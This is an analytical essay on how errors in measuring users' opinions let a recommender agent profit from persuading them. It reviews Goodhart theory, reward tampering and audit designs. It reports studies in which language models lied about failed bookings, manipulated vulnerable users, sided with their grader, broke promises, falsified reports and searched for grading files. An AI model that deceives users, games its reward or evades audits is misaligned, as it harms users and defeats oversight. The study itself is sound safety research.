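Cao's main diagnostic checks whether the summary has lost information relevant to predicting the treatment, the intermediate confounder, the mediator or the outcome. For each of these variables, the analyst fits one model with the summary and another with the summary plus the raw covariates. The summary fails the check if adding the raw covariates clearly improves predictions on held-out data. At strength 1, the diagnostic flagged the four-dimensional summary in every data set. At strength 0, where the summary was sufficient, it raised a false alarm in 2% of data sets with 1,000 patients and in none with 3,000.

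Comparing different summaries with one another was much less informative. The estimates from several summaries had an average range of 0.112 at strength 1 and 0.110 at strength 0, so the range did not distinguish a bad case from a good one. Agreement could also mislead. A summary built without the survey items gave almost the same indirect effect as the full one, but at strength 1 both were off by about 0.18. Another diagnostic checks whether the summary reveals the treatment so clearly that treated and untreated patients are no longer comparable. This was not a problem here.

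Cao also tried choosing the number of dimensions by how well the summary predicted treatment, mediator and outcome. At strength 1 this reduced the bias only to 0.163, because every available summary had lost the rare code. Adding three named covariates to the summary unchanged (two laboratory values and the rare code) reduced the bias to 0.005 and raised coverage to 96.5%. Adjusting for all 61 raw covariates also worked, with 92.5% coverage, but real records can have thousands of sparse and incomplete columns.

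The diagnostic can miss a weaker confounder in a small sample. At strength 0.5, it flagged the summary in 99% of data sets with 3,000 patients but in only 28% of those with 1,000. It compares the summary only with the recorded data, so it cannot detect a confounder missing from W, and a clean result does not prove that the summary is sufficient. The repair requires the analyst to know which covariates matter. Cao had designed the simulation and could name the lost code, but a recommender's designer would have to suspect that outside reading mattered and have a record of it. All the results come from one simulated design with a correctly recorded mediator.

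The diagnostic cannot be applied directly to the protected variable, because it works by adding the raw covariates back and the designer has no raw data on true opinions to add. Raw clicks might predict engagement better than a learned opinion variable does, but the improvement could come from mood or habit as easily as from a part of opinion that the variable missed.

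## Whether a small error in the representation means a small loss of safety

The agent's version of opinion will probably still be slightly wrong even after a designer corrects a noisy survey, combines two proxies or learns a representation. If the only fault is random noise, the residual path effect falls smoothly to zero as the measurement improves. This does not show that a nearly correct representation is nearly safe when it has other faults.

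But the agent's choice can change abruptly. In the two-feed example, raising the survey's reliability from 0.74 to 0.76 lowers the apparent direct effect of persuasion from +0.04 to −0.04 minutes, a difference of about five seconds. The agent then switches to the neutral feed, and its effect on the user's opinion drops from two points to zero. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves more generally that, in reinforcement learning, when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch an optimal deterministic policy from one to the other. The result also applies to a path-specific objective, since that is a reward too.

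With many options, suppose that option i has a direct value θ_i and raises opinion by α_i. The agent scores it as θ_i + cα_i, where c = (1 − ρ)β is the engagement per point of opinion that the model wrongly counts as direct. If the agent picks option i when option j has the higher direct value, then

θ_j − θ_i ≤ c(α_i − α_j)

The engagement lost by the mistake is at most c times the difference in influence, so it is small when c is small. The change in opinion has no such limit. A mistake requires α_i to exceed α_j by at least (θ_j − θ_i)/c, and this threshold rises as the survey becomes more accurate and c shrinks. For a given gap in direct value, a more accurate survey therefore leaves fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones involve more influential feeds.

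### What searching adds

A simple calculation shows how much an agent gains influence by searching through more options. Let θ_i and α_i be independent standard normal variables, and let c = 0.1. (With β = 2, as in the two-feed example, this means a reliability of 0.95.)

1. The scores are normal with variance 1 + c².
2. The best of n scores is on average κ_n√(1 + c²), where κ_n is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal numbers.
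3. Among options with score s, the average influence is cs/(1 + c²).
4. The chosen option's expected influence is therefore cκ_n/√(1 + c²).

Increasing the number of options from 10 to a million raises κ_n from 1.54 to 4.86 and the expected influence from 0.15 to 0.48. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for how far the best-looking of K noisy candidates falls short of its apparent value.

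The growth is slow because extreme values of a normal variable are rare. For large n, κ_n is roughly √(2 ln n), so multiplying the number of options by 100,000 only triples the influence. To reach an expected influence of 1, the agent would need to search about 10²³ options. The effect is also modest compared with chance. An agent with a perfect survey would choose an option with an influence above 2 about 2.3% of the time, and with c = 0.1 and a million options the rate rises to 6.4%.

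Each choice still flips at a threshold, but the thresholds differ between sets of options, so the average changes smoothly with c. Safety would decline gradually for a designer whose agent makes many unrelated decisions, but could drop suddenly for one who picks a single feed for every user.

Even in this favourable case, the size of the search matters. *The random analyst* (2026) shows that searching a large enough family of candidates can amplify a dependence between score and error, even as that dependence shrinks to zero. In the calculation here, the influence disappears as the number of options n grows only if c falls faster than 1/√(ln n).

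Repeating the choice matters more than adding options to it. If the agent chooses from 10 new options every day and the effects on opinion add up, the expected total after 100 days is 15, compared with a random spread of about 10. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of choices, whereas the expected effect of a single choice grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options.

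The calculation also assumes that direct value and influence are unrelated. If their correlation were 0.3, perhaps because people enjoy the feeds that persuade them, an agent with a perfect survey and a million options would choose one with an influence of 1.5 on average. This influence would be a side effect, since the agent would have no incentive to produce it. Setting c = 0.1 raises the average to 1.9, so the measurement error adds only about 0.4.

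### Heavy tails and single extreme options

The conclusion changes if a few options are far more influential than the rest. Suppose influence follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1. The median of the largest of K such draws grows in proportion to the cube root of K, by a formula in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026). The table compares the two cases, with direct value normally distributed in both.

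| Number of options | Expected best direct value | Influence of chosen option, normal case | Largest influence, Pareto case (median) | The same times c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 52 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.48 | 113 | 11.3 |

With 10 options, the Pareto tail hardly matters, because the error adds only 0.25 to even the most influential option. With around 100,000, the error on the most influential option is larger than the best direct value in the catalogue. With a million, the agent will usually choose the most influential option or one close to it, although an average option has an influence of only 1.5.

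A single unusual feed can turn a small error into a large loss of safety. Suppose the agent has a million normal options and one feed with a direct value of 0 and an influence of 100. With c = 0.1, that feed scores 10 and the agent chooses it. With c = 0.04, it scores 4, less than the best normal option, and the expected influence of the agent's choice falls from 100 to 0.19. The designer would have trouble noticing the danger from average measurement error, because one feed in a million barely affects the average. Cao similarly finds that reconstruction error does not bound bias.

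### What theory about wrong rewards implies

Most research on this problem concerns proxy rewards, which differ from what people value. It applies here if we treat direct value as the true reward and cα_i as the error. With a proxy reward, error matters because it displaces true reward. Here the error is also proportional to the agent's influence on opinion, so results that look mild for a proxy reward can be worse for a protected variable.

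*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure.

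Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields a true reward no better than average. If the error instead has a thin enough tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, the recommender gives users feeds with average direct value and extreme influence. In the thin-tailed case, direct value increases, but influence can still grow, as it does slowly in the calculation with normal distributions.

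The error may not be independent of the true goal, and could tend to rise or fall with it. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence. For normal variables, they find that optimisation keeps raising the true goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low true value, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The recommender would resemble this case if the most persuasive feeds were also the most tiresome.

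Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, made an earlier argument that does not depend on tails. They assume that people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, that limited resources force trade-offs, and that the agent's reward omits at least one attribute. If the agent's optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. Under further conditions, people can end up arbitrarily badly off. One example is a recommender rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement quality but not for diversity or community well-being.

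This argument applies here only in part. The theorem assumes that people want more of the variable, which need not be true of a protected variable such as opinion. If a feed gains clicks by using space that diverse content would have filled, the loss of diversity is a side effect that perfect measurement would not prevent. The theorem also concerns attributes that are missing altogether, so it can't show what a small error does. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses more generally when maximising a proxy is harmful.

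Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a proxy for human values can be almost right and still lead to catastrophe. In their continuous model, this remains possible however closely the proxy matches human values, and on however large a share of states, short of a perfect match. They construct such a proxy by copying the true value function and adding a thin spike at the worst state, which a powerful enough optimiser then finds.

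They emphasise that this shows only that such proxies exist, and they don't consider the one in the proof particularly natural. The errors from random measurement noise are also more limited. For a feed that earns engagement by raising opinion, the error (1 − ρ)αβ can't exceed the engagement that the feed actually gains through opinion. A harmless feed therefore can't have a tall spike, but the error is largest for the manipulation that gains the most engagement. The error isn't limited in this way when a learned representation mixes up variables.

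### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more hopeful result. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the situations that a trusted "base policy" encounters. Let q be the correlation, and let G and G* be the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations. They prove that

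G ≥ (1/q) · [G* − √((1 − q²)χ²)]

The χ² divergence measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy. It is the ratio of how often the agent encounters a situation to how often the base policy does, averaged over the situations the agent encounters, minus 1. The theorem assumes that the agent encounters only situations the base policy can also encounter.

In the normal calculation, if the base policy chooses options at random, the correlation between score and direct value is 0.995. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 options gives a χ² of 4.3, and the theorem guarantees a gain in direct value of at least 1.34, close to the actual 1.53. With 10,000 options, χ² is about 5,000 and the guaranteed minimum is negative, although the actual gain is 3.8. The guarantee is too weak to be useful here because it must hold for every distribution with the same correlation, including those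 with extreme options.

The theorem limits the loss of true reward but does not mention the protected variable. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) fills this gap for a single decision, since the average influence can't differ from that of the base policy by more than

σ_α · √χ²

where σ_α is the standard deviation of influence under the base policy. If χ² is 0.04, average influence changes by at most a fifth of a standard deviation, whatever is wrong with the representation. The same limit applies to direct value, so this protection leaves the agent little room to improve.

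Developers of language models usually penalise a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that it gives no such protection against heavy tails. An agent can behave normally almost all the time but very rarely take an extremely high-scoring action, which can make its average score arbitrarily high with almost no divergence. If influence had a heavy tail, an agent could produce a large average change in opinion in the same way, by drastically changing the opinions of a few users.

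When the agent acts over several steps, the designer must also limit how often it brings about unusual states. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a policy that chose nearly normal insulin doses at each moment but still took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that limiting changes in actions alone can't give a comparable guarantee in general. For a recommender, the relevant states include users' opinions, so the designer again needs to measure those opinions.

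### When approximation might be hopeless

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a fixed reward would need a vast amount of information to be safe in the hands of a sufficiently capable agent. They call a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. The agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. Their theorem states that if average performance stays above a safety threshold V†, then

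information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ D/p

D measures the gap between V† and what an agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to human preferences. The number p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. Suppose the threshold V† is 0.5, an agent maximising the unrelated reward would achieve 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. The factor 1/p arises because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must rank very many of them correctly.

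The main assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. Survey noise is much more regular, because the same number c determines the error for every feed.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover path-specific objectives, which can value the same engagement differently depending on whether it came through opinion. But if the designer leaves opinion out of the model, the agent maximises engagement, which is a consequentialist reward. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on doing nothing useful if the agent optimises it weakly enough.

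### Evidence from trained systems

In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy produced a policy that earned less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded autonomous cars for higher average speed. The cars learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. True reward, in thousands, was −2.3 under the base policy, −57.4 after unrestricted training, and −1.2 after training with a χ² penalty on unusual situations.

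*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that, in four combinations of environment and faulty reward, the agents' proxy reward rose rapidly and their true reward dropped once they reached a threshold of capability. The two rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so neither that correlation nor the earlier trend would have been adequate warning of the drop.

Results for choosing among language-model answers are more encouraging. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied systems that generate N answers and return the one with the highest proxy score. In theory, if the true reward has an upper limit, answer quality keeps improving as N grows when errors are independent and normal, but eventually returns to the average when errors are heavy-tailed. On public sets of answers to several kinds of task, failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.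 Kwa and colleagues likewise found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with thin tails. Neither finding shows how influence on people's opinions is distributed.

Gui and colleagues also show why small tests can mislead. In a test with N candidates, a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average result by at most Nδ times the range of the true reward. If the fault affects one answer in a million, it can change the average result of a test with 1,000 candidates by at most 0.1% of that range.

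Causal safety checks can also fail abruptly. Rovai (2026) found in *Who Verifies the Graph?* that a checker relying on a wrong causal graph kept issuing certificates that looked valid, while harm rose abruptly as hidden confounding grew stronger.

### Conditions for a gentle decline

A small error does no harm if the option with the highest direct value leads by enough. If its direct value beats every rival's by at least Δ, and no rival's influence exceeds its own by more than L, the agent makes the right choice whenever cL < Δ. This condition tends to be harder to meet when the agent searches more options, because the lead shrinks and the largest available influence rises. When direct values follow a standard normal distribution, the average gap between the best and second-best falls from 0.54 with 10 options to about 0.20 with a million.

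A designer can create a margin by requiring a minimum advantage over the default. In the two-feed example, requiring an advantage of half a minute would lower the reliability at which the agent starts to persuade from 0.75 to 0.625. The margin helps less with a million options, because many will pass the test and the agent will still rank those by the faulty score. The designer can protect against extreme options more reliably by limiting influence directly, for instance by keeping every feed close to an acceptable default, if the limit can be justified without measuring opinion.

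Another approach is to search less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend considering quantilisers, which choose at random from a top fraction of options instead of always taking the best. With c = 0.1 and a million normal options, choosing from the top 1% gives an expected influence of 0.27. Adding the feed with an influence of 100 raises this only to 0.28, because the agent chooses that feed once in 10,000 times. Choosing this way also lowers the expected direct value from about 4.8 to 2.7.

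### An experiment that would settle it

Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation would be a good place to test trained agents, because the experimenter knows every user's true preferences. The experimenter would add noise to the recorded preferences and fit the click model to the noisy records. Adding noise only to the forecast of default preferences would not be enough, because that creates no incentive.

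The experiment should separately vary the reliability of the records, the amount of search (catalogue size and training length), and the number of unusually influential articles. Runs with perfect records would measure side effects, and runs with no protection would show the full incentive. If the normal calculation is a good guide, the additional drift in preferences should be roughly proportional to 1 − ρ and grow slowly with the catalogue. If extreme options dominate, drift should stay low as reliability falls and then jump, at a higher reliability when the catalogue is larger.

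The comparison should be with what happens when nobody deploys a recommender. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use such a baseline to separate harmful results from those that are merely suboptimal. To measure how catastrophic a harm is, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Measuring this for a recommender would require a reward function for opinions, but an experimenter can measure drift from the baseline without one.

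## Whether the agent's actions change how the variable is measured

Random noise affects the records of every feed in the same way, but the error in measuring a user's opinion may also depend on the feed itself. Most of the corrections described so far assume that this dependence, called differential measurement error, is absent. In *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, VanderWeele and Li (2018) work out how much it can bias an estimated effect. In their terms, the feed is the exposure and the user's opinion is the outcome.

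Such errors can arise by accident. VanderWeele and Li discuss a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which women who reported little social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression. The women reported their support and their depression at the same time, and depression may make a woman rate the same support lower. A persuasive feed could similarly distort a survey. Users who read strong views every day may come to think of their own views as moderate and say so, even though their opinions have moved by two points.

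An agent may also produce the error because the error helps it meet its objective. If a feed's influence does not show up in the survey, its engagement looks direct, and an agent that searches many feeds will tend to pick that feed.

### A reading that moves with the feed

Suppose the persuasive feed lowers the survey answer by δ points relative to the user's true opinion:

M* = M − δA + ε

Only one step of the derivation for random noise changes. The shift is the same for everyone on a feed, so each point on the survey still predicts ρβ minutes of engagement, but the persuasive feed now raises the average answer by α − δ instead of α. The apparent indirect effect is therefore ρβ(α − δ), and subtracting it from the total effect gives

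apparent direct effect = θ + β[(1 − ρ)α + ρδ]

The first term in the brackets comes from noise and the second from the shift. With no noise (ρ = 1), the apparent direct effect is −1 + 2δ, so the agent persuades users when δ exceeds 0.5.

| Reliability ρ | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +3 | +4.5 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | +2 | +3 | +4 |

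The entries are apparent direct effects in minutes. When δ is 2, the survey shows no change in opinion, and the agent gets credit for the whole path, however reliable the survey is. When δ is above 2, a more precise survey makes the error larger.

A feed might also hide a fixed share s of its influence, so that δ = sα. The formula then becomes θ + αβ[1 − ρ(1 − s)], as if the survey had a reliability of ρ(1 − s). Hiding a quarter of the influence from a perfectly reliable survey has the same effect as using a survey with a reliability of 0.75.

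The shift affects only the comparison between feeds, where it looks exactly like a smaller change in opinion. The designer therefore can't detect it from any measurement on a single feed. Repeated surveys still agree as closely as before, and answers still predict engagement as well.

Correcting for a known reliability removes the noise term but leaves θ + βδ. If the feed shifts W directly, it breaks the condition that W respond to the feed only through opinion, and using two proxies leaves the same error. The two proxies still do better than a single uncorrected survey. With δ = 0.6 and a reliability of 0.5, the single survey gives +1.6 minutes and the two proxies give +0.2.

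### The direction of the error

In 2012 VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán used graphs with signed arrows to work out when such errors still allow conclusions about the direction of an effect. In *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, an arrow is positive if raising the cause shifts the distribution of the effect upward or leaves it unchanged, whatever values the effect's other causes take. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, and a path with an unsigned arrow has no sign.

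In the recommender, the arrow from opinion to the survey answer is positive, and the direct arrow from the feed to the answer is negative. If answers rise, the feed must have raised opinions, because its direct effect is to lower answers. If answers fall or stay level, the designer cannot tell how the feed affected opinions.

Even a clear sign is not enough for the guarantee, because a cautious agent needs a lower limit on the direct effect and the sign does not provide one. Suppose answers on a perfectly reliable survey rise by 1.2 points. Opinions must have risen by at least that much, so the direct effect is at most 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 minutes.

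*Methods in causal inference. Part 3* describes four types of error by asking whether one variable influences how another is recorded (a directed error) and whether errors in different variables share a cause (correlated errors). VanderWeele and Hernán studied an exposure and an outcome, so applying these types to a mediator is an inference. If errors in the survey and in logged engagement are correlated, each point on the survey predicts ρβ + c minutes instead of ρβ, and the apparent direct effect is

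θ + αβ − (ρβ + c)(α − δ)

| Type of error | Example | Apparent direct effect of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected, uncorrelated | Users answer carelessly | Too high |
| Undirected, correlated | Users who leave the app running also tick the top answer (c > 0) | Lower than with noise alone, possibly too low |
| Directed, uncorrelated | The feed makes users call themselves moderate (δ > 0) | Too high, even without noise |
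| Directed, correlated | Both of the above | Too high or too low, depending on the sizes |

A shift in the other direction (δ < 0) can block a harmless feed. Suppose the feed adds one minute of engagement and doesn't change opinions, but raises answers on a perfect survey by one point. The feed's apparent direct effect is −1, so the agent withholds it.

With yes-or-no labels, a shift in measurement can completely hide a large change. Suppose again that 30% of users are sympathetic on the neutral feed and 70% on the persuasive one, and that the classifier has 90% sensitivity and specificity on the neutral feed. The persuasive feed teaches users a new vocabulary, which halves the classifier's flagging rate for both sympathetic users and others. It then flags 34% of users on the neutral feed and 33% on the persuasive one. If the designer protects this label, the estimated direct effect is about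 3 minutes, as large as the total effect.

VanderWeele and Li prove a bound for this kind of error. If the exposure truly raises the outcome, then

true risk ratio ≥ observed risk ratio / max(s₁/s₀, f₁/f₀)

where s is the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, with (1) and without (0) the exposure. In the example, the observed ratio is 0.97 and both rates fall by half, so the true ratio is at least 1.94. The actual value is 2.33. But the designer has to know that the feed at least halves both rates. A designer who knows only that it changes them by at most a factor of two, in either direction, gets a lower limit of 0.49, which is useless. The theorem also gives no upper limit on the hidden influence. VanderWeele and Li developed it to check whether error alone could explain an observed effect, and they note that sensitivities and specificities are hard to obtain without a study that compares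 the records with an accurate measurement.

### Whether the objective rewards a false reading

Farquhar and colleagues score each action in a simulation with a forecast opinion m̂, so the survey answer after the action never enters the score and the agent has no control incentive on M*. But if the designer fitted the simulation to logs of a shifted survey, the score of each feed still contains the extra ρβδ minutes. The agent will then choose feeds whose influence was hidden in the logs, even though its model doesn't reward hiding it. It can exploit only the shifts already in the logs.

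An agent trained on live readings can have an incentive to influence the measurement. Suppose the designer surveys users after each feed and sets the reward to engagement minus ρβ minutes for every point by which answers exceed the default. The average reward is still θ + β[(1 − ρ)α + ρδ], but now a causal path runs from the action through the survey answer to the reward. Lowering the answer by one point adds 2ρ minutes to the reward, whether or not the opinion changes. In this version, the protection itself creates the incentive, because the survey had no effect on reward before the designer protected opinion.

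The agent can also discover, by trial and error, new ways to shift survey answers. For example, just before the survey, it might show users a message about how open-minded they are. If this lowers answers by a point without reducing engagement, the persuasive feed's score under a perfect survey rises from −1 to +1. Decoupled approval would remove this kind of gain, but it needs feedback on an action the agent didn't take, and nobody can survey users about the effect of a feed they haven't seen.

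*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term input tampering for cases where an agent changes the relation between the state of the world and what its reward function observes, beyond the intended range. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds visible in a goal area and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent needs the same observations to choose its actions, it loses information by tampering. A recommender that uses clicks to choose feeds but is scored by surveys has no such reason to keep the surveys accurate.

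One remedy in that paper is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from raw observations. This requires a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal the truth. For opinions, both requirements raise the measurement problem again. Reading the agent's internal states doesn't avoid the problem either. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that if people base their feedback on an interpretation of a network's internals, training can give the network an incentive to mislead the interpreter.

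### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training leads a model to take actions that corrupt a measurement. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, ticket booking, advice on risky actions and political questions.

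The booking task is closest to a shifted survey, because the model's message changed the user's rating without changing the true variable, which was whether the user had a ticket. The model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

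Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity.

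In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. A check based on averages can hide this kind of targeting. If a feed lowers survey answers by five points for 2% of users and has no effect on the rest, the average δ is only 0.1, but an agent that chooses a feed for each user could still persuade exactly that 2%.

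These experiments show that agents can learn to change a reading through ordinary training, sometimes within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. But no real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. The corrupted rating was also the reward, whereas a path-specific objective uses the reading to subtract an effect. The results therefore apply more to agents trained on live readings than to agents scored in simulation.

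### Detecting a false reading

A model that predicts readings accurately may have to represent how an action changes them, and a designer could try to use that knowledge to detect tampering. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four data sets to test this idea. Each has a trusted part, where all measurements are correct, and an untrusted part, where some cases look good on every measurement although the desired outcome did not occur. A detector has to distinguish these fake positives from real ones without correct labels for the untrusted part.

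One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. A program can remove the diamond, add a rock of the same hardness and overwrite the other two measurements. Such fake positives made up 10% of cases in the untrusted training data.

The most direct use of multiple measurements was to train a classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests partial tampering. The hope was that it would also recognise cases where tampering had succeeded on every measurement. The results varied:

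- On the vault programs, four techniques clearly beat simple baselines.
- On stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor, three techniques helped but fell far short of a classifier trained on the correct labels.
- On texts with artificial editing rules, looking for disagreement worked better than the baselines but again fell short.
- When the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, no technique made significant progress.

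For the recommender, the trusted part could be users on feeds whose effects the designer understands well. If answers rise by 2 points on one survey and 1.4 on another with the same scale, the feed must be changing how at least one of the surveys measures opinion. But Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no agent learned it by optimising a reward. An agent under training could look for shifts that the detector misses, especially if the designer uses the detector's output in the reward. Their outcomes were also yes-or-no facts with definite answers, which opinions rarely have.

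### Models that side with their grader

An agent that pursues a good reading behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the reading and the goal agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell these agents apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs in training. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The more a model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more it seeks reward.

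One experiment compared four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotes, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often on average across 14 evaluations. The influence of the other authorities relative to one another changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

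| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

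These results concern the motive for differential error, because a model whose honesty depends on what the grader rewards would have a reason to change a reading whenever the grader relied on it. Checkpoints from the same run also opened or searched for grading files in up to a third of samples on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. But the main experiment changed the models' beliefs about the grader, not the accuracy of a measurement, so it gives no estimate of δ, and it did not involve path-specific objectives. The evidence for growth during training comes from one run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The fine-tuning may have had other effects on the models, but that would not easily explain why the late checkpoint responded much more strongly than the early one.

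### Measuring before the action

A reading taken before the action cannot depend on it, so it is a safe value for m̂, as in the fixed baseline. But the designer can't use it in place of a later reading to estimate the direct effect. Users who start with the same opinion and see different feeds end up two points apart, so comparing their engagement gives the total effect of +3 minutes, and the agent persuades. An earlier reading is enough only if the designer records engagement before opinions have had time to change, for instance on the first post a user sees.

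The advantage also fades when the agent acts repeatedly. Monday's feed can influence the reading used as Tuesday's baseline. A reading from before the user joined the service avoids this problem, but it becomes outdated as opinions change for other reasons.

### Measuring where the agent cannot reach

A designer can move the survey to another organisation and hide its questions, timing and results from the agent. This prevents the agent from altering stored answers or placing a message just before the survey. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats isolation and encryption as temporary defences, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them.

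Isolation also doesn't stop the agent from changing the measurement by influencing the respondent. In the booking experiment, the model never touched the rating button but still changed the rating through what it told the user. Similarly, a feed that makes people think of themselves as moderate will change their answers in any interview that asks them to describe themselves. Answers about specific decisions, or observations of behaviour away from the service, may be harder to influence, but the designer would have to show this for each measurement.

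### Random audits

An audit compares the cheap survey with a better measurement M**, such as a long interview, for a few randomly chosen users. The designer can build the comparison into the reward. If each user has a probability q of an interview, and I is 1 for those interviewed and 0 for the rest, the reward uses

M* + (I/q)(M** − M*)

in place of the survey answer. Averaged over the random choice of users, this equals M**, so shifting M* gains the agent nothing on average, however small q is. The designer can estimate from the interviewed users what a point of M** is worth in engagement. The interview's reliability and shift then replace the survey's in the formula. With a reliability of 0.9 and no shift, the apparent direct effect is −0.6 minutes and the agent shows the neutral feed. If the feed shifts interview answers too, the agent persuades once that shift exceeds a third of a point.

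The number of interviews needed depends on how many feeds the designer checks. Suppose opinions have a variance of 1 among users on each feed, the survey has a reliability of 0.7, and the designer interviews 100 users on each of two feeds. The estimated difference in shift then has a standard error of about 0.1 points, or 0.2 minutes of engagement. Doing the same for 1,000 feeds would take 100,000 interviews. The designer could instead interview only users of the feed the agent finally selects, where a hidden shift is also most likely.

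The agent must not be able to predict who will be interviewed. Williams and colleagues' model distinguished two kinds of user from a few lines of description, so an agent might treat likely interviewees differently if it could identify them. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, models recognised that they were being tested for favouring the grader and sided with the users for that reason. Drawing the sample after users have seen their feeds prevents the agent from adapting to the choice. The sample must also be large enough to include the people at risk. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 will include two of them on average, but about 13% of such samples will include none.

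## Whether more data and more capability correct the error

More data and more capable agents may reduce the need for interviews and audits, which are expensive, but this depends on what is wrong with the record of opinion. A designer might hope for it because an agent that has learned from more users and predicts them better should also have a better idea of what they think.

### What extra data averages out

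Suppose each survey answer is M + C + ε. The term ε is carelessness, which is different each time a user answers. The term C is a lasting gap between what the survey measures and the user's opinion, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever a question suggests. Both average zero and are independent of the feed and of everything that affects engagement. If opinion and ε each have a variance of 1 among users on the same feed, averaging k surveys of each user gives a reliability of

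ρ = 1 / (1 + Var(C) + 1/k)

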